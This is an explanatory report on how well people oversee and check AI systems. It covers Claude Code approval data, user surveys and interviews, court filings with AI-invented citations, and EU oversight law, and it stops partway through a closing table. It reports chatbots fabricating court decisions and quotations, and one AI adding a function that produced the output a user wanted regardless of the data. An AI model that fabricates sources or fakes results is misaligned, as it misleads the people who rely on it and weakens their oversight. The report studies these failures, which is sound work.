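Anthropic has compared how people with different amounts of experience supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that can take actions such as changing files or running commands. At the time of the comparison, users had to approve each action by default. They could also let the agent work without approval and interrupt when they wanted to change something.

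Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

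Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve one action at a time, while experienced users let the tool work and step in when necessary. This could be sensible oversight, because a programmer who tests the finished program may catch errors that weren't visible in any single command.

The increase in interruptions may not mean that experienced users are more vigilant. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore have replaced refusals with interruptions without intervening more often overall. In a sample of interruptions, Claude judged that users stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the tool was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much in another 17%. These figures do not show how often users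 let an error pass.

The most experienced users also used the coding tool unusually heavily. The comparison, which Anthropic published in February 2026, included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start, as heavy users of Bing Copilot did.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This could be reasonable if nearly all the requested actions are harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. At some point in each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request.

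Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Early in a session, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused only about 5%. At least within a session, more practice at approving commands went with less attention to them. This resembles the prevalence effect in face matching, where people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. However, testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker or less careful than the others from the start.

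The testers worked in a practice environment on projects that were not their own, so they had little to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the test concerned dangerous commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic checker to replace these requests. The checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The test did not measure how many harmless commands people or the checker would have blocked by mistake.

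Users were much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so not every rejection means that the plan was bad. But a plan describes what the tool will do in terms of the user's goal, while a single command may be hard to understand or seem trivial. Equally experienced users may therefore review a tool's work carefully at one stage and almost automatically at another.

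### How many workers taught themselves

These records do not show whether users, experienced or new, were trained or taught themselves. Surveys give a rough idea of how common self-teaching is.

*Nearly 90% of Workers Are Using AI at Work* (Ticong, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 workers by Study.com, an online education company. Of these workers, 46% had learned to use AI through self-teaching and trial and error, and about 33% had received training from their employer. In the survey, 68% felt moderately or very confident using AI for everyday tasks.

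Study.com sells courses, so it has an interest in showing that workers lack training. The 46% may also include people who received some instruction or correction, such as someone who started by experimenting at home and later took a course at work. It is therefore only a rough estimate of the share who are informally self-taught, and the confidence figure does not separate them from trained workers.

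Official surveys are larger but measure different things. Cedefop (2024), the European Union's agency for vocational training, found that 15% of workers had taken part in training on AI tools in the previous year. The survey used random samples of about 500 workers in each of 11 countries, 5,342 in total (Pouliakas and Becuwe, 2024, *AI and the EU skilling challenge*). This makes it more reliable than a typical company survey. However, the other 85% were not all self-taught, because some did not use AI at all and others may have had training earlier.

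Cedefop also found that 44% of workers thought their employer was unlikely to provide AI training. The survey dates from early 2024, and more employers may offer it now.

Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) gives indirect evidence that workers often start using AI on their own. Between September 2024 and July 2025, 22% of Canadian workers said they had used generative AI at work in the past year, while 12% of businesses reported using AI. The agency says the difference may partly reflect workers who adopted the tools independently of their employers.

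The two percentages are hard to compare, because one is a share of workers and the other is a share of businesses. A few large companies can employ many people, so 12% of businesses could employ well over 12% of workers. The survey is better evidence of how quickly use is growing. The share of workers who had used generative AI rose from 17% at the start of the survey to 30% at the end, so many users were still fairly new to it.

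### How often people say they check

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports another survey, which the University of Melbourne conducted in many countries with the accounting firm KPMG. Of the employees surveyed, 66% said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

The first figure would include anyone who skipped the check even once, perhaps for an unimportant email, so it does not show that two thirds of employees usually skip it. The second figure counts only mistakes that people knew about, and they may have made others. Still, it shows that many people eventually discover some of their errors, so they get some feedback from their experience with AI.

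The survey also found that employees with AI training were more likely to trust AI at work and to say it made them more efficient. This could mean training teaches people to use AI well, enthusiasts are more likely to take a course, or both. The finding does not show that trained employees check AI outputs more carefully.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked people in more detail how they check AI outputs. The 192 participants in their online survey, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, answered multiple-choice and open questions. Five had never used a language model, and the other 187 described their experience with ChatGPT and similar tools.

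| How often people said they verified the output | Share |
|---|---|
| Always | 38% |
| Sometimes, depending on the situation | 51% |
| Never | 11% |

These answers suggest much more checking than the Melbourne figure does, but they probably overstate it. Some participants who said they always verified the output also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. They may have thought of checking as something they do only to facts, which would be a serious gap for someone in the clerk's position.

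People who checked selectively chose what to check in different ways. One participant was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have serious consequences, if they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. The first two reasons can lead someone to check an answer that looks right. Another participant verified answers only when they seemed wrong or unclear, so that person will miss errors that look right and never learn about them.

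Most participants (82%) already knew that chatbots can make things up, and 68% said they had experienced it. Another 14% were unsure whether they had, which may be the more accurate answer for many of the others. When the researchers showed everyone an example of a false answer, at least two people seem to have lost trust immediately. One of them had already used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, but only after seeing the example wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

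Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust sensibly as they gain experience, but their survey supports this only in part. Participants described their past in a single survey, so they could have misremembered how their trust developed. Half (49%) said that encountering false answers had not changed their trust. The researchers also recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not apply to German-speaking users in general.

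### Mistakes that changed how people work

Interviews offer the best evidence for self-teaching, because some people describe learning to check AI outputs after something went wrong. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. All but one actively used language models, mostly ChatGPT.

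One doctoral student who had relied heavily on ChatGPT to write code for statistical analysis found that a graph stayed the same whatever data they entered. ChatGPT had added a function that generated the kind of result the student wanted, and the student had accepted it without noticing. Around the same time, the student spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to perform another operation, then learned how to do it from documentation and videos in half an hour.

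The student now consults documentation, research papers and a programmers' forum first, and the chatbot last. Only the graph's strange behavior revealed the false function. If the graph had responded plausibly to new data, the student might have published the results.

Other students had also developed checks. Of the 36 students, 31 verified answers outside the AI tool, and 12 compared answers from different models. Twenty-two had stopped using AI for some tasks because dealing with its failures took too much effort. One stopped asking it for research papers after it repeatedly made them up, and concluded that finding real ones another way would be just as quick.

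Viana and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which a failure makes people aware of a risk, they find a way to reduce it, and they continue until the next failure. The cycle depends on people noticing the failure. One student rejected advice to sterilise live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. Someone who knew nothing about frogs might have followed the advice, or passed it on to a colleague without learning the result.

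Anthropic found a similar pattern in *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026. The company invited people who had registered for one of its AI courses to talk to an automated interviewer about recent work. Of the 129 who started, 94 finished. Among those who answered the questions on experience, about two thirds used AI every day, and about two thirds had used it for at least six months.

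Fifty-one percent described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a software test or another person. Some used a second AI tool, which is a weaker check if both tools make the same mistakes. A minority checked only by reading the output, and an even smaller share did so on technical tasks.

The difficulty with checking that people named most often was a lack of subject knowledge. Anthropic had expected it to be a lack of time. Some people without a technical background had let Claude guide them through building software and could not tell whether its decisions were good. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice on plants. These accounts are consistent with the experiments, in which people judged answers much better when they already knew the subject.

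Eighteen interviewees gave a substantial account of an error they had missed at first. Half of them said the experience had changed how they worked. For example, some now made Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation, and others approved each step of a long task instead of only reviewing the result.

People can make these changes without getting better at spotting errors. Asking for quotations can make statements quicker to check, provided the person finds each quotation in the source. If the clerk required the chatbot to quote the claim file for every statement in a summary, false statements would be easier to catch. If the summary left out an exclusion, that would still be hard to notice, because there would be no statement to check.

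The interviews also show that people can work out useful checks without instruction, but not how many do. About nine of the 129 people Anthropic interviewed said that a missed error had changed their habits. All 129 had signed up for a course, which suggests that they were unusually interested in using AI well, and they were not paid for the interview. Viana and colleagues paid their participants, but these were graduate students with research experience and good access to sources, and many office workers have neither.

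Both groups also described their own habits, and nobody tested how well the checks worked. People remember dramatic failures better than ordinary ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. They may also describe how they work at their best. The clerk might truthfully tell an interviewer that they compare summaries with the claim file, without mentioning the 85 that went through unopened.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) combined self-reports with a test. It surveyed students and staff at a German university in three rounds over six months. Each round had between 21 and 36 participants, not always the same people. The share of participants using AI daily rose from 52% in the first round to 96% in the last, when all of them used ChatGPT.

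Participants also solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. On the hardest, 48% answered correctly, but confidence in the answers was about 35 points higher. Only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem rated their confidence, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same group. People were less confident that they could prove an answer correct than that it was correct, by about 14 points on the hardest problem.

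Some of these users therefore seem to have known that they could not fully check what they believed. This awareness could be useful in a workplace where they can pass a doubtful answer to someone who knows the subject. But the study had few participants, the people taking part changed, and there was no comparison group, so it cannot show whether six months of heavy use made them better or worse at checking.

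## Court filings and other cases where AI errors got through

Court records are more independent than interviews, which depend on what people remember and choose to tell, because a judge or an opponent has looked up the cases that a filing cites, and the person who filed it often has to explain what went wrong. Most of these failures began when someone used a chatbot to help write a legal argument and the chatbot invented a court decision or a quotation from one.

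The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the decisions when challenged and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

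The split is clearest for the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database on 12 October 2026, of which 885 (59%) came from people representing themselves and 587 (39%) from lawyers. The proportions have been steady. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) used figures taken from the database in July and put the self-represented share at 59% for 2025 and 61% for 2026.

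Lawyers know the subject, can look up a case, and have a professional duty to do so. The 587 cases involving lawyers show that subject knowledge offers little protection when nobody checks. An invented case can look just like a real one, and no lawyer can remember every real one. CourtListener, a free legal database, contains more than 18 million citations.

People representing themselves often lack the training and the means to check a chatbot's legal answers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, point out that many American decisions are available only through paid services, and that courts' instructions for people without lawyers do not mention invented citations. A tenant could still use the free site CourtListener to check that many of the cases a chatbot cites exist, but would first need to know that a chatbot might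 invent them. Judging whether a real case supports the tenant's argument is harder. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether people representing themselves can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

The split does not show which group checks better, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. If lawyers filed 500,000 and self-represented people filed 50,000, the recorded failure rates would be about 0.1% for lawyers and 1.8% for self-represented people. If those totals were reversed, lawyers would have the higher rate.

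AI use in court documents seems to be common. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share containing text flagged by an AI detector rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. The 1,492 cases are few compared with that much use, and Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many, all things considered.

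### Asking other chatbots to check

The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) describes a lawyer who drafted two briefs in an employment dispute, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and then ran them through other AI tools to look for errors. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* names those tools as Claude, Gemini and Grok. The lawyer filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions.

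The opening brief contained 23 quotations from court decisions, and 21 of them were invented. Most of the decisions were real, so confirming that each case existed would have missed most of the problem. One quotation about the rules for summary judgment, a way of ending a lawsuit without a trial, was attributed to a 2011 decision that never mentions summary judgment. If the lawyer had picked one quotation at random and searched for it in the cited decision, the chance of discovering an invention would have been 91%.

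The judges found the false quotations themselves. The opposing lawyers had answered the brief's arguments and seem to have learned of the problem only when the court raised it. The lawyer who filed the brief said they had not known that AI often fabricates legal sources. The court accepted this but still imposed a $10,000 penalty, because reading the cases would have revealed the errors.

Mixon, who works for the same court, writes that the four tools amplified each other's fabrications. The court's account is more limited. It does not specify which tool invented which quotation, or whether the lawyer asked the other tools to look up the cases or only to proofread the text. The errors did, however, remain after several AI tools had processed the briefs.

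AI can check legal citations better when it can look up the cases. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them. When the model could search legal databases and the web, it found 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than when it could not. It caught every nonexistent case and 82.6% of the altered quotations, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The results suggest that a lawyer gains more from a tool that looks up the source than from asking a second chatbot that cannot, although these percentages do not measure how many correct citations the model would wrongly flag.

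### A lawyer who repeated the mistake

A lawyer in New York kept making such errors after learning about them. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), federal judge Katherine Polk Failla describes a brief from June 2025 that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. Two days after the filing, a lawyer for another defendant sent the brief's author a list of the errors.

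The lawyer explained that some citations came from a personal collection of cases and that a subscription to a legal database had become too expensive. The lawyer had used other tools to format and cross-check the citations, including vLex, a legal research service with some AI functions. These tools "did not flag the inaccuracies", and the lawyer had accepted suggested formats or assumed that the citations matched cases in the collection. In an interview for Law360's *NY Judge Wants Atty To Explain Bogus AI Citations*, the lawyer argued that AI legal research tools should have access to the databases needed to check that research.

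Cost may explain some of the first errors, but not the later ones. The lawyer's written apology to the court contained another false quotation, and a new brief in August cited another nonexistent case. The lawyer had meant to cite a real decision that was already in several documents in the lawsuit, including one of the lawyer's own. That decision was the first result in a Google Scholar search that the lawyer sent to the judge.

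By August the lawyer knew that the citations could be false, because the other defendant's lawyer had given prompt, specific feedback and the judge had issued a warning. So a lack of knowledge about the tool no longer explains the failure. Judge Failla concluded that the lawyer refused to verify the filings, and entered judgment against the client without deciding whether the client's arguments had merit. The lawyer had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access within reach but did not act on it. One extreme case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that feedback does not help someone who keeps the same routine.

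The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a lawyer argued in defence that "only" 14 of 60 cases were invented. Such a mixture can mislead someone who checks only a few cases. A person who opened three at random would have had a 44% chance of finding all three genuine. Opening ten would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one invented case.

### When everyone relies on someone else's check

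Sometimes the person who approves a document does not know that AI helped write it. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a 2025 Utah case, a law clerk took a citation from ChatGPT, and neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the document before filing it. According to Charlotin, the lawyers said they had not known that AI had been used. Their opponents discovered that the cited case existed only in ChatGPT's output. A reviewer who knows how chatbots fail cannot apply that knowledge to a document they believe a colleague wrote unaided.

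404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* examined dozens of court records and found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. One Florida lawyer hired a paralegal to help write a brief, then read and finalised the draft without opening the cases it cited, which is a poor way to find an invented case.

An AI error can also get past a judge. Charlotin's database lists both a lawyer and a judge as having relied on AI in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case involving one invented decision and one misstated rule. An appeals court reversed the judgment in May 2026.

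Outside the courts, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed in 2025 to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited research that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic noticed the errors after the government published the report. The accounting firm KPMG had a similar problem with a report about AI, according to Hale (2026) in TechRadar.

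It is unclear whether anyone at Deloitte or in the government opened the references before publication. Extra reviewers add protection only if they check the sources themselves, because if each assumes someone else has done so, three reviews may catch no more invented references than one.

### What the lawyers said they had believed

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyzed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. In many of them, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can give inaccurate results. About half of the law firms involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms may have less money for databases and fewer colleagues to check a draft. But small firms are very common, so these figures don't establish that their lawyers are more likely to file invented citations.

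Others had learned to trust a tool by using it. One lawyer in Washington told a court that they had started using an AI product from the legal publisher Lexis the previous summer, had never had a problem with it, and would have highly recommended it. They had also ignored the publisher's warning to check citations. The lawyer may have missed earlier errors, or the tool may have worked well until then.

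A lawyer in Louisiana said they had checked citations with a Westlaw product without realising that it included AI-assisted research. They thought they were consulting an independent source. Knowing more about the tool could have helped this lawyer check the citations better.

These explanations should be read with some caution because the lawyers gave them to judges who were deciding whether to punish them, and ignorance sounds better than carelessness. Vaquill lists several orders in which judges wrote that a more candid response might have earned a lighter penalty, which gives lawyers a reason to be honest but also to sound remorseful. 404 Media looked specifically for lawyers who had offered a formal explanation or apology, so its sample leaves out those who said nothing.

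### What court cases cannot show

The database cannot provide a hit rate, because it leaves out the errors that people caught before filing. Suppose chatbots produced 1,000 drafts with invented citations, lawyers caught the problem in 950, and courts noticed 20 of the remaining 50. The database would list 20 cases, and the lawyers' hit rate would be 95%. If chatbots instead produced only 50 such drafts, lawyers caught none, and courts noticed 20, the database would still list 20 cases, but the lawyers' hit rate would be zero.

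Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An invented citation that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up does not appear in the database.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, though delays in finding and recording decisions could account for some of it. If better tools account for the rest, users are receiving fewer invented citations but may be no better at catching them.

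Improvements may not have reached all users at the same time. Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and found that GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented 6.57% of its legal citations, a higher rate than that of some earlier models. At that rate, a document with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented citation, if the errors were independent. Newer models may do better.

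Courts are also more likely to record nonexistent cases than poor arguments, because it is easy to prove that a case doesn't exist, while a poor argument may look like a lawyer's ordinary mistake. Hicks lists what it takes to catch each kind of error.

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free citation lookup |
| The case is real but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
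| A later decision has overturned the case | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

Almost anyone can catch the first error once they know to look, but catching the last requires a lot of subject knowledge. According to Langham, most cases in the database involve invented decisions. The records therefore probably understate how much a lawyer's training helps with other AI errors, because they show trained people failing at a check that hardly requires training.

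Court records also seldom show how someone learned to use AI. Many of the lawyers probably taught themselves, but a judge deciding on a penalty has little reason to ask. Often the court does not even establish which tool they used. Vaquill lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of its 587 cases involving American lawyers.

A court could learn more by checking every citation in a random sample of new filings, including those nobody had questioned. It could also ask the people who filed them whether they had used AI, how they had learned to use it and what they had checked. This would still miss errors that people corrected before filing, but it would let the court compare self-taught and trained users, which the present records do not allow.

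## What human review rules assume about the reviewer

Lawyers had a professional duty to check their citations before chatbots existed, but for many other kinds of work, rules about who should check an AI system's output are still taking shape. Two European laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contain detailed rules. Both call for a reviewer who is competent and free to disagree with the system, but neither sets a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch.

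### What the AI Act expects a reviewer to be able to do

The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The rules divide the work between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things reviewers should be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares these with the abilities a self-taught user probably has. The second column is inferred from experiments and surveys, most of which did not involve high-risk systems.

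| What Article 14 should make possible | What a self-taught user can be expected to bring |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system's abilities and limits, and spotting malfunctions | Knowledge of the errors they happened to notice |
| Staying aware of automation bias | Often a general awareness that AI tools make mistakes |
| Interpreting the output correctly | Depends mainly on their subject knowledge |
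| Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output | Able to do so if the employer allows it and they suspect an error |
| Stopping the system safely | Able to do so if there is a working stop button |

Providers can build the last two abilities into a system, but a reviewer has to suspect an error before using them. Good design can give the reviewer causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight, but it can only make another, epistemic access, easier.

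Awareness of automation bias may do little by itself. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on providers, because the bias also depends on the context in which people use a system. A provider can warn the insurance clerk about over-reliance but can't give the clerk more time to open claim files. The paper also questions whether the law should address the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

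According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. An employer would probably struggle to meet this requirement by pointing to months of unsupervised practice, because the article lists training separately from competence. But it doesn't say how much training is necessary or how to test competence, so an employer might send the clerk on a two-hour course that leaves them just as likely to miss a policy exclusion.

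IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough for human oversight. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person can recognise a bad output or has time to look for one.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, applies to a much wider range of workplace tools, including ordinary chatbots. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

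The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The regulation explains that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

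It is unclear how much protection the change removed. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, report that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme achieving what Article 4 originally required. They suggest that company courses mostly teach people to be productive, that nobody enforces a minimum quality, and that researchers developed the existing tests for students and the general public. An employee could learn to write excellent prompts on such a course without learning how the tool fails.

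Before the amendment, the Commission had advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", according to a copy of its guidance from the law firm Sidley. That advice still makes sense for someone in the clerk's position, who may learn from the instructions that summaries can contain omissions but not what is missing from a particular summary.

The Omnibus kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were not ready. The table shows the position in December 2026.

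| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in its weaker form |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules will generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system after December 2027 without having to meet Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

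The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for some regulated products, provided other EU law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers. This power does not extend to Article 26.

### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, including when a contract makes such a decision necessary or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

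Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's result without having any real influence on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve every automated decision. The review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

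An automated step can count as a decision even when a person takes the final step. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Suppose the insurer used an AI system to recommend whether to refuse claims, and the clerk approved its recommendations after reading only the AI summaries. Even with full authority to overrule the system, the clerk would not have considered all the relevant data. Opening each file would make the review much more likely to pass the test, but the clerk might still miss 40% of the wrong recommendations. The guidelines set no minimum share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer must catch, so a company can document a careful procedure without knowing how well it works.

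The law may change. The law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the wider Digital Omnibus package also contains proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

### Everyday uses outside these rules

Many self-taught users fall outside the AI Act's duties on reviewers. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German technology association VDE, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act therefore doesn't require a tenant who asks a chatbot about notice periods to have any training or to check the answer, even though they could lose their home if it is wrong.

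Most workplace uses also carry few obligations. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its answers to common questions. The estimate predates ChatGPT and counts systems rather than how often people use them, so it gives only a rough idea of how much everyday use falls outside the Act's requirements.

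The same chatbot can be low-risk in one job and high-risk in another. IAPP contrasts a tool that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but it does not list summarising claims. The clerk's chatbot might therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 26, although the insurer would need to check how staff actually use it.

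Using a general chatbot to write emails, reports and ordinary software will usually fall outside those two articles as well. A lawyer's use of one to draft a brief will too, because the list covers AI that helps courts and judges research or interpret the law, not AI that helps lawyers. Article 4 still applies when people use AI for an organisation, and the GDPR applies if the result is a significant, solely automated decision about a person. Professional rules can also require checks, and many lawyers have been penalised for not making them.

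### How human review has performed

In a 2022 critique of oversight policies, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents. According to Sterz and colleagues, many of these policies restricted fully automated decisions or emphasised human discretion. Green argued that there was too little evidence that people could do the job the policies gave them. People sometimes accept wrong outputs and sometimes overrule correct ones, and remedies such as training have had inconsistent effects.

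Green also warned that a promise of human review can make a flawed system seem acceptable. If the insurer tells customers that a person checks every summary, they may worry less about how often the chatbot is wrong. Green proposed requiring institutions to show evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. The insurer would then have to show that its clerks catch enough errors, rather than waiting for a customer to prove that the clerks miss too many.

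The critique applies most strongly to predictions, such as whether someone will commit another crime, because the reviewer usually has no correct answer to consult. A clerk with a claim file can check a summary against it. Green's demand for evidence is still just as reasonable here, and much easier to meet, because the insurer can compare a sample of summaries with the files.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human review prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, followed by interviews and workshops. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that the researchers had programmed to be fair, and others used a generic system that discriminated.

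Participants were equally likely to follow the fair and discriminatory systems, according to the European Commission's summary of the research. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. It concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The EU Policy Lab (2024) earlier reported that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. They could have done so and still failed to treat the discriminatory system with more caution, if they followed only a few recommendations from either system. The experiment is therefore not simply an example of people trusting AI too much.

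Participants also had to spot a particularly difficult kind of error. Suppose a biased system recommends 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. No single recommendation would reveal the bias, because a fair system would also reject some good female applicants. Out of 20 men and 20 women, the biased system would recommend 12 men and 8 women on average. A fair system that recommended half of each group on average would still favour men by at least that much about 13% of the time by chance.

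Someone who can see hundreds of decisions at once is much better placed to find a pattern of discrimination. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct individual outputs and people who monitor a system's results over days or weeks. The second group can compare how a system treats men and women and have it redesigned if necessary. Most self-taught users see only their own cases, so even a skilled one could miss the discrimination.

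The experiment therefore can't show how often the same professionals would notice an invented qualification in a summary of a CV. It does show that working in the relevant field did not make them rely less on the discriminatory system.

### What people can contribute even if they miss errors

A reviewer may know something that the system doesn't. HIIG, a Berlin internet and society research institute, examined lending decisions and argues that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer could ask why an applicant's income fell last year and learn that the applicant was on parental leave. That information would improve the decision even if the officer could not have found a mistake in the system's calculations.

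Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators identified errors by automated systems. Even an imperfect reviewer can be worth having, and Green's critique is a reason to measure this benefit rather than assume it is zero.

A second argument for human review is accountability. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that responsibility can be hard to assign when several organisations develop, supply and use a system. A named reviewer gives the customer someone who can explain the decision and correct it.

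But being responsible for a decision does not give someone the means to improve it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor arrangements can leave people responsible for harm they cannot really prevent. If the insurer expects the clerk to approve 100 summaries in an hour, the clerk's name on each one mainly shows whom to blame. Managers who set that pace should share the responsibility.

People affected by a decision can also find errors that the reviewer missed. When the insurer refuses a claim because of a wrong date, the customer may have a receipt showing the right one. If a different employee then examines the receipt and the original file, the appeal can succeed even though the clerk saw nothing wrong with the summary.

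Appeals will reveal only some mistakes. Suppose four wrong summaries get past the clerk, two harm customers, and one of those customers appeals. The insurer may correct that case but will probably never hear about the other three. Customers have little reason to report a mistake that benefits them, and some may not know they can appeal or that the company used AI. Once Article 26 applies, organisations will have to tell people when they use many of the listed high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them.

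These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they do not make that person reliable at catching errors. The insurer could value the clerk's knowledge of customers and still need another way to find missing exclusions.

### Ways to make review work better

An employer can improve review without making every self-taught user an expert. The table lists five changes, the problem each addresses, and how well the evidence above supports the change.

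| Change | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test reviewers on known errors before appointing them | Job titles and self-ratings are poor guides to who can spot errors | Inference from large differences between people on face-matching tests |
| Insert known errors into routine work and report the results | Reviewers rarely hear about errors they approved | Feedback tested in face matching and with AI advisers; inserting errors into routine AI review is an inference |
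| Send outputs to people who know the subject | Reviewers don't recognise that an answer is wrong | Some ways of dividing decisions tested; benefit for everyday chatbot use is an inference |
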